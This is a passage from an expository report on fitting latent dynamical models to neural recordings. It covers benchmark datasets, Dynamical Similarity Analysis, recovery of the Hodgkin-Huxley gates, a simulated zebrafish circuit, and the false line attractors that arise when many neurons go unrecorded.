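In the second task, MultiTask, one network learns 15 short cognitive tasks. It has 20 inputs, of which 15 indicate the current task, four carry noisy sensory signals and one is the cue to hold fixation. One task is to remember an angle during a delay. The network stores the angle on a ring of stable fixed points, which is a line attractor bent into a circle. When it is time to respond, the input changes and the ring rotates into dimensions that drive the output.

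In RandomTarget, the third task, the network moves a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles to random targets while occasional bumps push the hand off course. Each movement changes the arm's position, which changes the network's next input. Versteeg and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three datasets and arguably the one most like a real recording. Nobody yet fully understands how the trained network solves the task, even though all its equations are available. A fitted model could therefore match the network perfectly without explaining its computation.

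To produce a dataset, the researchers run the trained network on many trials and record its hidden units. They pick a random subset of these units and use each one's scaled activity as the firing rate of a simulated neuron that emits Poisson spikes. The fitted model receives the spikes of some of these neurons and learns to predict the rates of all of them. Users can provide the true inputs or have the model infer them.

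Since the true firing rates are known, the benchmark can grade reconstruction without the noise of spikes. Its measure is Rate R²:

Rate R² = Σᵢ Var(nᵢ) · R²(nᵢ, n̂ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the true rate of neuron i, n̂ᵢ the predicted rate, and Var the variance over time. The weights keep neurons that barely respond to the task from dragging the score down. They can also hide a failure. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 9 and the model predicts it with an R² of 0.95, while a second has a variance of 1 and the model misses it entirely. Rate R² is then about 0.86. If the second neuron is one that responds only while the memory flips, the model may have missed the very part of the flow that controls flipping.

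Across 30 fitted models of different sizes, Rate R² rose almost linearly with co-smoothing, which can be computed without the true rates. This supports using co-smoothing to judge how well a model recovers firing rates in real recordings, but not how well it recovers the flow field.

Versteeg and colleagues ran three standard models on all the datasets. On the three-bit task, LFADS and a simpler recurrent autoencoder recovered latent activity close to the truth. The linear dynamical system did not, as expected, since it cannot have separate stable states. On the remembered-angle task, it also made errors during the delay that would have led it to respond too early. On RandomTarget, the hardest dataset, all three models seemed to capture the broad shape of the activity. But all three had received the true inputs, which include the positions of the target and hand and the length and velocity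 of each muscle. These inputs could produce much of the right shape by themselves, so the linear model's success there is weak evidence that its dynamics are correct.

### Comparing fixed points

A more direct check is to compare the fixed points of the fitted model with those of the network that generated the data. The benchmark includes a tool that finds the fixed points of both systems with the input held at a value the researcher chooses. The researcher can then see whether the fitted model has the same number of fixed points, with the same arrangement and stability.

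On the three-bit task, wrong fixed points are easy to spot because there should be eight stable ones at the corners of a cube. Some models that had to infer their inputs reproduced the latent activity almost exactly but still had the wrong fixed points. Comparing fixed points is much less informative on RandomTarget, because the search for them holds the input constant, while the network's input during the task is always changing.

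A fitted model can also have fixed points in the right places but with the wrong time constants. A Princeton senior thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), added a task in which a network compares two streams of randomly timed clicks. The thesis compared both fixed points and time constants, and found that fitted models could match the data without preserving the characteristic time constants of the task-trained networks. In a task like this, the time constant determines how much the first clicks affect the decision.

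### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Fixed points describe the flow only where it is almost still. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares two systems using whole trajectories and gives the result as one number.

The analyst begins with a delay embedding, which joins the activity at each moment to the activity at several earlier moments in one long list. A single reading can be ambiguous. A pendulum at the bottom of its swing has the same position whether it is moving left or right, but two successive positions reveal the direction. Extra dimensions can also make a nonlinear flow easier to describe with a linear model. Take the system

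dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y + x²

and add a third variable, w = x². Then dw/dt = −2w and dy/dt = −y + w, so all three equations are linear. Delays don't usually give such an exact result, but they can bring a nonlinear system closer to a linear one.

The next step is to fit one matrix A to each system by least squares, so that multiplying the embedded activity by A gives the best prediction of the embedded activity one step later. The analyst then compares the matrices of systems X and Y:

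DSA(X, Y) = min over C of ‖A_X − C·A_Y·C⁻¹‖

Here C can be any rotation or reflection, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is the difference that remains under the C that makes the two matrices as similar as possible. Versteeg and colleagues use a version that expresses the distance as an angle from 0, for the most similar systems, to π/2.

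For example, let A_X have 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and A_Y have 0.5 and 0.9, with zeros elsewhere. The two systems have the same two decay rates, but on swapped axes. A reflection swaps the axes back, so the distance between the systems is zero.

*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) uses DSA to compare networks trained on the same task, and describes it as insensitive to differences in the geometry of their activity. The alignment step guarantees this only for rotations and reflections. The earlier example of a change of axes turned the matrix [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] into [[0.9, −0.4], [0, 0.5]] without changing the activity of any neuron. No rotation can bring these two matrices closer than a distance of about 0.31, so comparing the latent states directly would show a difference between two descriptions of the same system. Rescaling the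 data to have equal variance in every direction before fitting A removes this particular problem, so the measured similarity depends on how the data are prepared.

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested DSA against two older measures, Procrustes alignment and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the shapes of paths but not how the system moves along them. They made two copies of pieces of Lorenz paths, added a different sample of noise to each copy, then reduced the noise in steps. Both copies had the same underlying dynamics, so an ideal measure would not have changed. Over 1,400 comparisons, DSA changed by 0.017, Procrustes by 0.039 and CKA by 0.045.

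Guilhot and colleagues also mixed a second Lorenz path into one of the copies and gradually faded it out. A good measure should fall in a straight line as the second path disappears. All three measures nearly did, with straight-line R² values of 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA. Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage in these trials "very slight". They report a clearer advantage on recurrent networks that learned a combined task from its parts, where only DSA ranked the networks in the expected order.

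The same trials showed a weakness that matters more for grading a fitted model. When the two copies had the same dynamics, DSA gave a value further from zero than the other two measures did. A DSA distance of 0.3, for example, has no fixed meaning, and Versteeg and colleagues likewise advise looking at relative distances. DSA can help decide which of two fitted models is closer to a known network, but not whether the closer one is right, and for a brain there is no known network to compare with. *Beyond DSA* (2026) instead proposes a comparison based on conjugacy, the criterion Göring and colleagues used to decide whether a fitted system is correct.

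### The hidden gates of a nerve cell

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical pulse in the giant nerve fiber of the squid with four variables. One is the voltage V across the membrane. The others are three "gates", n, m and h, which lie between 0 and 1 and control how easily currents flow. The conductance for sodium is proportional to m³h, and that for potassium to n⁴. Each gate moves toward a target that depends on the voltage:

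dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V), where x is n, m or h

Experimenters could measure the current and voltage but not the gates. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, a September preprint, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) asked whether machine learning could recover the gates and their equations from the same two measurements. The system is a single cell, but fitting a latent dynamics model to a population poses the same problem.

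The researchers simulated 2,600 trajectories and used 2,080 for training, 260 for validation and 260 for testing. The trajectories came from current clamp, in which the experimenter injects a chosen current and records the voltage, and voltage clamp, in which the experimenter imposes a voltage and records the current. The main model took 15 milliseconds of history as input and predicted the next 20. It had between one and six latent variables, K, and no access to the gates during training or model selection. The researchers did help the model by building in two assumptions that are close to the true form of the equations: each latent variable relaxes toward a voltage-dependent target, and the current is a sum of conductance-like terms.

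Zang and colleagues then froze each model and tested it in four ways. First, they measured how well it predicted the response. Second, they fitted a map from the latent state and the voltage to the three gates, n, m and h, and checked whether the map decoded the gates on new trajectories of familiar kinds. Third, they applied the same map, without refitting, to four kinds of stimulation not used to train the model. Fourth, they used the map and the chain rule to convert the model's flow into gate velocities, and compared these with the velocities given by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

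The table shows the results of the first and third tests. Prediction error is in units of the standard deviation of the response, so always predicting the average response would give an error of about 1.

| Latent variables | Prediction error | Spread across five seeds | Windows with the right number of spikes | Gate R², new protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 27% | – |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.039 | 27% | – |
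| 3 | 0.455 | 0.0004 | 32% | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.007 | 37% | 0.601 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.033 | 49% | 0.806 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 0.032 | 52% | 0.841 |

The fit became reproducible with three latent variables, the true number of gates, but models with six recovered the gates most reliably. With three variables, the error dropped and the five training runs almost agreed. Gate decoding from these models had an R² of 0.995 on familiar protocols, but only 0.378 on new ones. The six-variable models reached 0.841 on new protocols, although most of their variance still lay in three directions.

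High decoding scores on familiar protocols were also easier to get than one might expect. In one matched set of runs, a model with only one latent variable scored 0.937. The three gates tend to move together, and the decoder also received the voltage, so it could recover much of the information missing from the latent state.

None of these models predicted very accurately under current clamp. The three-variable models had an error of 0.755, compared with 0.154 under voltage clamp, and predicted the right number of spikes in only a third of the windows. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when prediction is nearly perfect, though it is much stronger evidence about what happens when the decoded states are.

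### Right states, wrong velocities

Voltage clamp gives the cleanest comparison, because the experimenter sets the voltage and the model doesn't have to predict it. Zang and colleagues evaluated the states and the velocities at the same 39,616 points, all from periods when the command voltage was constant. The fast gate m gave the following R² values:

| Latent variables | m from the voltage alone | m from voltage and latent state | Velocity of m |
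|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The results in the second column are less impressive than they seem, as the first column shows. The m gate responds so quickly that it is usually close to its target, which depends only on the voltage. The decoder could therefore estimate m mostly from the voltage, and the latent state added a small but real improvement. When the voltage stepped to a new value and the latent state stayed fixed, the decoded m jumped by a median of 0.21 to 0.25. The true gate typically moved by only 0.027 in one time step, because a gate needs time to respond.

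The velocities of the slower gates agreed better with the true equations. With three latent variables, they reached 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h. An exact identity shows why a fast gate is more demanding. Write x for the true gate, x̂ for the decoded one and e = x̂ − x for the state error. The error in velocity is then the sum of two terms:

- the model's velocity minus the Hodgkin–Huxley velocity at the decoded state x̂
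- the Hodgkin–Huxley velocity at x̂ minus the Hodgkin–Huxley velocity at the true state x

The second term is (x∞ − x̂)/τ − (x∞ − x)/τ, which simplifies to −e/τ. For a state error of 0.01, its size is 0.1 per millisecond when the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds and 0.002 per millisecond when the time constant is 5 milliseconds.

An error in a gate's decoded state matters more when the gate should be moving slowly. A gate with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds that is 0.1 below its target moves at 1 per millisecond, so a state error of 0.01 changes its velocity by 10%. If the gate is only 0.01 below its target, the same state error produces a velocity error as large as the velocity itself. Fast gates spend most of their time near their targets, where a decoder that looks almost perfect can get the velocity entirely wrong.

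The two terms can also cancel. If one is +0.1 and the other −0.1, the model gives the correct velocity even though the decoded state is wrong and the model's law differs from the true law at that state. Matching velocities at sampled points are therefore better evidence for the model's law when the state error is also small.

Small decoding errors, magnified by the identity, may explain some of the disagreement. In one audit of the three-variable models, the term −e/τ was about three times as large as the other. In a separate check on the voltage-clamp points, Zang and colleagues removed this term by starting the true equations and the model from the same decoded state and comparing their next steps. For the three-variable model, the R² between the two changes in m was only 0.14. So at least on these points, part of the disagreement came from the fitted dynamics as seen through the decoder.

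To test whether the decoder was at fault, the researchers applied known invertible transformations to the true gates and ran the same procedure on the results. The velocity of m scored 0.995 after a linear transformation with a shift and 0.970 after a nonlinear one, so the procedure can identify the right dynamics even when the variables have been transformed. Training the decoder to match the velocities lowered the velocity error only to 93–97% of the size of the true velocity, hardly better than assuming that the gates don't move, and made the decoded states worse. Larger decoders and finer time steps did not eliminate the error either.

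Other models had the same problem. A sequence model called S4D, the best predictor in the comparison, decoded m with an R² of 0.993 but m's velocity with an R² of 0.406. Another comparison tested a method that searches for compact equations, with and without the experimenter's command as an input. Both versions recovered the gates about equally well on new protocols, at 0.735 and 0.740. But under voltage clamp, the version with the command scored 0.628 on velocity, while the version without it scored −0.124, which is worse than a constant guess.

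Zang and colleagues reasonably limit their conclusion to the models and decoders they tried on simulated cells with fixed parameters, since a better decoder might exist. But a neuroscientist with a real recording has even less information and would normally end the analysis at the decoded states.

### A simulated zebrafish

The Hodgkin–Huxley models were mediocre at predicting spikes. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) studied models whose predictions were almost flawless. They used a simulated larval zebrafish that turns and swims to follow moving stripes. Visual signals reach eight units in an early stage of the pretectum, a visual area of the brain. These drive 24 units in a later stage, which drive four command units for swimming and turning. The late units have no connections to one another and no memory of their own, so their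 activity at any moment depends only on the early units.

The researchers recorded all 36 units for 400,000 one-millisecond time steps under four patterns of visual motion. They used three patterns for training and ordinary testing and held out the fourth. A language model then wrote and revised code for the rule that updates activity from one step to the next, and an automated search tried up to 500 versions. The researchers told the language model that the test would include new visual patterns and asked it for the underlying causal rules, but the search ranked versions only by their error over 256 steps on familiar patterns.

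The correct equations, when given the visual input, predicted the activity with an error at the limit of the computer's precision. Without the input, they did worse than a naive forecast that activity would stay the same, because the true circuit decays to rest when nothing drives it, whereas constant stimulation sustained the recorded activity. An analyst who left out the input and chose models by forecast error would have rejected the correct equations in favor of the naive forecast.

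Every model in the search received the visual input. The researchers ran the search once with no information about the circuit and once with a description of its wiring. The table compares the best-scoring model from each run. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and lower numbers are better in every row.

| | No wiring information | With wiring information |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
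| Prediction error, new pattern | 0.140 | 0.00027 |
| Error in effective connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in recovery from a push, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Error in recovery from a push, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The model without wiring information had an error of 0.005% of the activity range on familiar patterns and 14% on the new pattern. Choosing the model with the lowest error on familiar patterns seems to have increased the error on the new one. Among the 50 top-ranked models from the same search, the median error on the new pattern was 0.8%, so the chosen model's error was about 17 times as large as was typical for that group.

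Lueckmann and colleagues computed how a small change in each unit of the winning model affected every other unit one step later. In the true circuit, the late units respond to the early ones. The model largely missed these connections and had the late units drive one another instead. A neuroscientist who read the model's equations as a description of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the population has recurrent dynamics.

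The false recurrence works as a shortcut because the late units' previous activity predicts their current activity well, even though it doesn't cause it. The early units change slowly, with a time constant of about 100 milliseconds at rest and 500 during a swim, so the late units barely change from one millisecond to the next. The shortcut would stop working when a new stimulus put the units into unfamiliar combinations of activity. When all the units started at maximum activity and were left to relax, the model also produced oscillations that the true circuit doesn't have.

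The connection measurements are harder to interpret because the researchers averaged them over states in which all 36 units were equally active and there was no visual input. The simulated fish may never have been in such states, so some of the error could come from bad extrapolation rather than from the rule the model used on the recorded paths. The failure on the new visual pattern doesn't depend on which states the researchers averaged over.

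The wiring information fixed most of these problems. It included a table of 192 true-or-false entries showing which early units connect to which late ones, but not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. From this information and the activity, the search recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and the relative strengths of the connections. The wiring diagram helped here by ruling out models that the activity alone couldn't, whereas Jonas and Kording had found that a complete diagram didn't explain their chip.

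It did not, however, lead the search to discover that the late units lack recurrence. The instructions already stated that these units depend only on the current activity of the early units, not on their own past. They also named the visual signal that drives each early unit and stated that swimming changes the early units' dynamics. The search had to find only the signs, strengths and nonlinear functions within a layout that was already correct. It also had noiseless recordings of every unit and an error-free wiring table. Lueckmann and colleagues leave noisier data and partly observed circuits to future work, so it is unknown how much of the repair would remain if neurons were missing or a real wiring diagram contained errors.

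## Unrecorded neurons and false attractors

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded every unit of their simulated fish, but nobody can do that with a cortical circuit. Experimenters can now record up to tens of thousands of neurons at once, which is still a tiny fraction of most circuits. Researchers have hoped that a small sample is enough when activity is low-dimensional, because each neuron then carries a mixture of the same few signals.

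*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this hope on simulated networks. The researchers fit student models to the activity of a small subset of the neurons in teacher networks. They made the test easy in other respects, since the input was either known exactly or pure noise, and in most tests the students' units obeyed the same equation as the teachers'. The students still ended up with attractors that the teachers didn't have.

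### Two circuits that keep a running total

The first two teachers both add up an incoming signal over time, and both follow the equation

τ dx/dt = −x + Jx + bu

where x is the activity of the D neurons, τ the time constant of a single neuron, J the connection matrix, u the signal and b the strength with which the signal reaches each neuron. A pattern of activity with a real eigenvalue λ of J has the time constant τ/(1 − λ). An eigenvalue of 0 therefore means that the pattern fades as fast as a single neuron would, and an eigenvalue of 1 means that it never fades. (The Jacobian's eigenvalues, used earlier, are lower by 1 because they include the decay term −x.)

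In a line attractor network, one eigenvalue is 1 or very close to it and the rest are well below. The classic version connects each of its D neurons to every other with weight 1/(D − 1). The signal adds up along the pattern in which all neurons are equally active, and this pattern lasts. The network requires very precise tuning. If the top eigenvalue is 0.999, weakening every connection by 1% cuts the memory's time constant by more than 90%, and strengthening every connection by 1% makes the activity grow without limit.

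A feedforward chain keeps the total without a self-sustaining pattern of activity. Each pattern excites the next, and the signal lasts until it reaches the end of the chain. All the eigenvalues of J are 0, but the connections are highly non-normal, and a chain of D patterns can hold a signal for a time on the order of Dτ. Changing the strength of the links leaves the eigenvalues at 0, so it can't make the activity grow without bound. Each pattern can also involve every neuron, in which case the chain is not obvious from recordings.

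Qian and colleagues built one 500-neuron network of each kind. In the chain network, they added connections from every pattern to the last one so that the network's activity would be approximately low-dimensional, like the line attractor's. For each network, they then fitted a linear dynamical system with five latent variables to the activity of 25 neurons, 5% of the total. The fitted system also received the true input.

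Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a single very slow pattern. A common summary of such a result is the line attractor score, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants in the fitted model. A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next slowest. Nair and colleagues introduced the score in a 2023 study of the mouse hypothalamus and interpreted values above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, which means that the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest.

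The true scores follow from the eigenvalues the researchers chose. The line attractor had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 of 0.2. Its two longest time constants were therefore 1,000τ and 1.25τ, which gave a true score of 9.6. In the chain, every time constant was τ, so the true score was 0. The fitted flow field resembled the true one for the line attractor but not for the chain.

The two networks may have been harder to tell apart because the recording lasted just 50τ. In that time, the line attractor loses only about 5% of what it stores, and a chain of 500 patterns is still far from the end of its memory. Recording for several hundred time constants after the last input might have separated them better, because a chain eventually runs out of patterns.

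### What the student estimates

To find the source of the error, Qian and colleagues analyzed a case they could solve exactly. The teacher and the student are both linear, and independent noise of equal strength drives every neuron. This setting favors the student because the noise pushes the teacher in every direction, exposing parts of the flow that task activity might never reach.

The teacher has the connection matrix B. The student has one unit for each recorded neuron, and the researchers choose its connections to be the most probable ones given the recording and a mild preference for small weights. For an infinitely long recording, the result is

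Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

The formula is a regression that predicts the recurrent input to each recorded neuron from the activity of the recorded neurons. The matrix P selects the recorded neurons. S is the covariance matrix of all the teacher's neurons, so PSPᵀ contains the covariances among the recorded ones. Each neuron's recurrent input is an entry of Bx, so BS contains the covariances between recurrent inputs and activities, and PBSPᵀ keeps those for which both the input and the activity belong to recorded neurons. ρI favors small weights and disappears as ρ goes to 0.

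If the experimenter records every neuron, P is the identity matrix, S cancels when ρ is 0, and Â equals B. If not, we can separate the observed neurons (o) from the hidden ones (h). With ρ at 0, the formula becomes

Â = B_oo + B_oh S_ho S_oo⁻¹

The first term contains the true connections among the recorded neurons. The second term is the input from the hidden neurons, which the regression attributes to whichever recorded neurons are correlated with them. This omitted-variable bias doesn't shrink as the recording gets longer.

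### One neuron at the end of a chain

The bias is easiest to see with a single recorded neuron. The following example is this report's own calculation, based on the formula above. Suppose that D neurons form a chain in which each excites the next with weight 1. If we measure time in units of τ and scale the noise so that an isolated neuron has a variance of 1, the equations are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + noise

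dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + xₖ₋₁ + noise, for k = 2, …, D

All the eigenvalues of the connection matrix are 0. Once the variances and covariances have stopped changing, they satisfy two rules:

Var(xₖ) = 1 + Cov(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)

Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = ½[Cov(xⱼ₋₁, xₖ) + Cov(xⱼ, xₖ₋₁)], for j ≠ k

Any term that refers to neuron 0 is zero. With two neurons, the variances are 1 and 3/2, and the covariance is 1/2. If an experimenter records only the second neuron, whose recurrent input is x₁, then PBSPᵀ is 1/2 and PSPᵀ is 3/2, so the estimate is 1/3. The student is therefore a unit that excites itself, although the teacher contains no loops.

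With three neurons, the rules give Cov(x₁, x₃) = 1/4, Cov(x₂, x₃) = 7/8 and Var(x₃) = 15/8, so the estimate is 7/15. For a chain of D neurons, let V be the variance of the last neuron. By the first rule, its covariance with its input is V − 1, so the estimate is (V − 1)/V and the fitted time constant is V. Applying the rules repeatedly shows that V is the sum of the first D terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …, whose (k + 1)th term is (2k choose k)/4ᵏ.

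| Neurons in the chain | True eigenvalues | Estimated eigenvalue | True time constant | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | all 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | all 0 | 7/15 | 1 | 1.875 |
| 10 | all 0 | 0.72 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | all 0 | 0.91 | 1 | 11.3 |
| 500 | all 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 25.2 |

The student's activity also has variance V, exactly matching the recording's. Input from the rest of the chain makes the last neuron fluctuate more than an isolated neuron would, and a single unit can fluctuate that much only by exciting itself. V grows roughly as 2√(D/π), so quadrupling the chain's length roughly doubles the fitted time constant.

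The size of the error depends on which neurons the experimenter records. Recording only the first neuron in the chain gives the correct estimate, 0, and recording only a neuron partway along gives the same estimate as recording only the last neuron of a chain that ends there. Recording more of the chain also reduces the error. In the chain of three, recording the last two neurons instead of only the last lowers the largest estimated eigenvalue from 0.47 to about 0.19.

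A careful experimenter could notice the error at long lags. At a lag of ten time constants, the autocorrelation of the last neuron in the chain of 100 is about 0.35, while the student's is 0.41. At thirty time constants, the values are about 0.02 and 0.07. Detecting such small differences would take a long recording.

Qian and colleagues derived the general result for a fixed number of recorded neurons at the end of a very long chain. The estimate approaches a short chain whose first unit has a self-connection of 1, so a single unit with perfect memory replaces all the unrecorded neurons. One eigenvalue approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, as in a line attractor. In their simulations of this case, with 25 recorded neurons and chains of up to 1,000 neurons, the gap between the two longest time constants widened rapidly once the chain passed a certain length.

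### Strong amplification in low-rank networks

Even a two-step chain can look like an attractor if the link is strong. In the two-neuron example, a link of weight w gives the second neuron a variance of 1 + w²/2. A weight of 10 therefore gives a fitted time constant of 51, although the true time constant is still 1.

The low-rank teachers that Qian and colleagues studied work in much the same way. Their connection matrix is MNᵀ, where the r columns of M are perpendicular to the r columns of N. The network amplifies activity along N into activity along M, but activity along M drives no further activity, so every eigenvalue of the matrix is 0. When the amplification is strong, most of the activity lies along M and is therefore approximately r-dimensional.

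For an infinitely long recording of such a teacher, the student has r eigenvalues close to 1. In simulations with finite recordings and little noise, it had r − 1 such eigenvalues. With 5% of the neurons recorded, the student therefore had a false line attractor when the teacher was rank two and a false plane attractor when the teacher was rank three. The students still reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly.

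According to Valente and colleagues, a latent model of a noisy rank-two network may need four dimensions. These students had 25 units, so too few units can't be the whole explanation. The 25 recorded neurons probably contain very little information about the weak activity along N that drives the strong activity along M, so the student has to reproduce the strong activity through some other mechanism.

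The formula for Â maximizes the probability of each very short step given the state just before it, and a model in which activity barely changes can predict such steps well. In the two-neuron example with a link of 10, the recorded neuron's correlation with its own activity ten time constants earlier is below 0.001, but the student's is 0.82. A simple comparison at long lags would reveal this error. Qian and colleagues also used a more sophisticated method to fit latent linear models to the same low-rank teachers, and these models also had a few greatly exaggerated time constants, so the problem is not limited to this estimator.

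### False oscillations and fixed points

In a linear network, an eigenvalue above 1 would make activity explode, so a fit to stable activity avoids it. Nonlinear networks lack this safeguard, because the response of each neuron saturates. Qian and colleagues used teachers of the form

τ dx/dt = −x + B tanh(x) + noise

If an eigenvalue of B has a real part above 1, the resting state at zero is unstable. The activity may then settle at another fixed point, behave chaotically or follow a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats indefinitely.

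One teacher had 500 neurons and a rank-two connection matrix whose nonzero eigenvalues were 0.5 ± 0.5i. Its activity close to rest spiraled back to zero with a time constant of 2τ. A student fitted to 10% of the neurons had a pair of eigenvalues with real parts above 1, and it oscillated forever.

To check whether their estimator caused the false attractors, the researchers tried three other common methods: CORNN, which turns the fit into a convex optimization problem; backpropagation through time, the standard way to train a recurrent network; and FORCE, which adjusts the weights while the network runs. All of the methods gave the wrong attractors, often because they overestimated the eigenvalues, which produced a false limit cycle. The comparison was imperfect because CORNN required slightly different equations for the teacher and student, and the FORCE fits used only the first 5,000 of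 30,000 time steps, since fits to the full recording missed prominent early activity. Even so, it would be surprising if four such different methods shared a flaw unrelated to the unrecorded neurons.

In examples with rank-three teachers and 5% of the neurons recorded, students also had stable fixed points that the teacher lacked, or failed to reproduce some of the teacher's.

### Why small latent spaces favor attractors

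The integrator test used five latent variables, more than researchers would usually choose. They commonly use the smallest number that explains a set fraction of the variance. Qian and colleagues calculate that this procedure would give at most two latent variables for the two integrators.

Two latent variables can't form a long chain. If each one faded as fast as a single neuron, they could pass a signal along for only about 2τ, so the model needs at least one large eigenvalue to hold a signal for 50τ. The selection procedure therefore rules out the chain before anyone compares the two mechanisms. The mistake doesn't show up in the variance explained, because the attractor model fits the recorded activity well.

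A high line attractor score requires both a slow eigenvalue and a gap between the two longest time constants. A chain of five latent variables, each with a time constant of 10τ, could hold a signal for about 50τ and still score 0. But if the recorded activity lies close to a single direction, a model with one slow variable can do the same more simply, and a researcher who prefers simple models will usually choose it. That preference is reasonable when two models make the same claim about the mechanism, but these two make different claims.

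### When the line attractor is real

Missing neurons cause fewer problems when the teacher has symmetric connections, where the weight from one neuron to another equals the weight in the opposite direction. For long recordings with ρ close to 0, Qian and colleagues proved that each of the student's eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest, is no larger than the teacher's eigenvalue of the same rank. Missing neurons therefore can't create a slow pattern in such a network. For normal matrices more generally, the real parts of the student's eigenvalues stay within the teacher's range, but the gaps between them may be wrong.

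They also proved that a nearly perfect symmetric line attractor survives heavy subsampling if its slow pattern is spread across the neurons. If the teacher's top eigenvalue is 1 − ε and the experimenter records d of its D neurons, the student's top eigenvalue falls short by at most an amount on the order of εD/d.

A small error in an eigenvalue can still cause a large error in the estimated length of a memory. Suppose a symmetric network of 500 neurons has eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.2, as in the earlier test, and its slow pattern is spread evenly over all the neurons. With 25 neurons recorded, the same formula gives the student a top eigenvalue of 0.980 and a line attractor score of 5.4. The student is correctly labelled a line attractor, but its time constant is 51τ instead of 1,000τ. With only one neuron recorded, the fitted time constant is 3.2τ. The last neuron of a 500-neuron chain gives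 25τ, so an experimenter who recorded only that neuron and one from the symmetric network would think the chain had the longer-lasting memory pattern.

The absence of a slow pattern is therefore more informative than its presence. If a reasonably large sample of neurons shows no slow pattern, the circuit is unlikely to be a symmetric line attractor. A circuit that does show a slow pattern could be a line attractor, a chain or a low-rank network with strong amplification.

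In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), students recovered the oscillation of one low-rank teacher and, when given the correct input, the approximate ring attractor of another. These results fit the pattern, since the teachers had the dynamics that the students found. They don't show what the method would infer from a teacher that holds a signal without an attractor.

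### Hidden units and delays

Giving the student hidden units to stand in for unrecorded neurons may not fix the problem. When Qian and colleagues added 200 hidden units to a student fitted to 10% of the neurons in a non-normal teacher with less structured connections, the student still overestimated the eigenvalues. With 50 recorded neurons and 200 hidden units, the student was half the size of the 500-neuron teacher, so the result doesn't show what a full-sized student would do. But size alone may not help, because a larger student can represent either a long chain or an attractor, and both may fit the recording equally well.

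Delay embeddings, the first step of Dynamical Similarity Analysis, are another way to compensate for missing neurons. Qian and colleagues embedded the recordings from the two integrators, using 5 to 20 delays, and plotted the two largest components. The plots didn't appear to distinguish the circuits. This check was preliminary, and the longest embedding covered only about 4τ of a 50τ recording, so longer delays might do better. Even then, the researchers point out, most delay methods don't provide equations for how the variables affect one another, which is what distinguishes a chain from an attractor.

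### How many neurons would be enough?

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* that recording a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a population represents at a given moment, but predicting how its activity will evolve over several seconds may require recording millions.

Part of their argument concerns network size. They built networks of very fast neurons, with time constants of about one millisecond, that had to store one bit using a single latent variable. A thousand neurons could support a latent variable that changed nearly as fast as the neurons, but they needed about a million for one that changed over seconds.

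They also analyzed a simple model with two stable states and asked how accurately an experimenter could estimate the rate at which activity moves away from the unstable point between them. When the N recorded neurons are a small part of the network, the error is proportional to T/√N, where T is the timescale of the latent variable. A timescale ten times as long therefore requires a hundred times as many neurons for the same accuracy. This is probably because a slow rate is a small difference between two large quantities, recurrent excitation and decay, so a sampling error that is small relative to the excitation can still be larger than the difference.

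Real requirements could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the experimenter already knows the weights of the recorded neurons. It also assumes that the system has two stable states. Recording more neurons would then give a more precise measurement of those states, but the calculation doesn't address whether it would prevent a chain from looking like an attractor. That also depends on the recorded share of the circuit. In the simulations by Qian and colleagues, the false line attractor emerged when this share was low enough, and even a recording of tens of thousands of neurons may cover only a small share of a cortical area.

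More measurements can also make fitted models agree with one another without making them right. In the simulated nerve cell discussed earlier, Zang and colleagues found that additional branches of the current reduced the variation between fits, but this did not show that the models had recovered the dynamics.

### Adding the wiring diagram

A wiring diagram, or connectome, provides information that recordings lack. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave the student network the teacher's exact connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. The wiring alone often did not determine the dynamics, even when the networks performed a specific task. Adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove the ambiguity.

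This result for partial recording is much more encouraging than the one with unconstrained students, probably largely because there are fewer unknowns. A network of 500 neurons has 250,000 possible connections, but a student that already has the wiring needs to estimate only 1,000 numbers if each neuron has one unknown gain and one unknown bias. However, the test was idealized because the student's wiring matched the teacher's perfectly.

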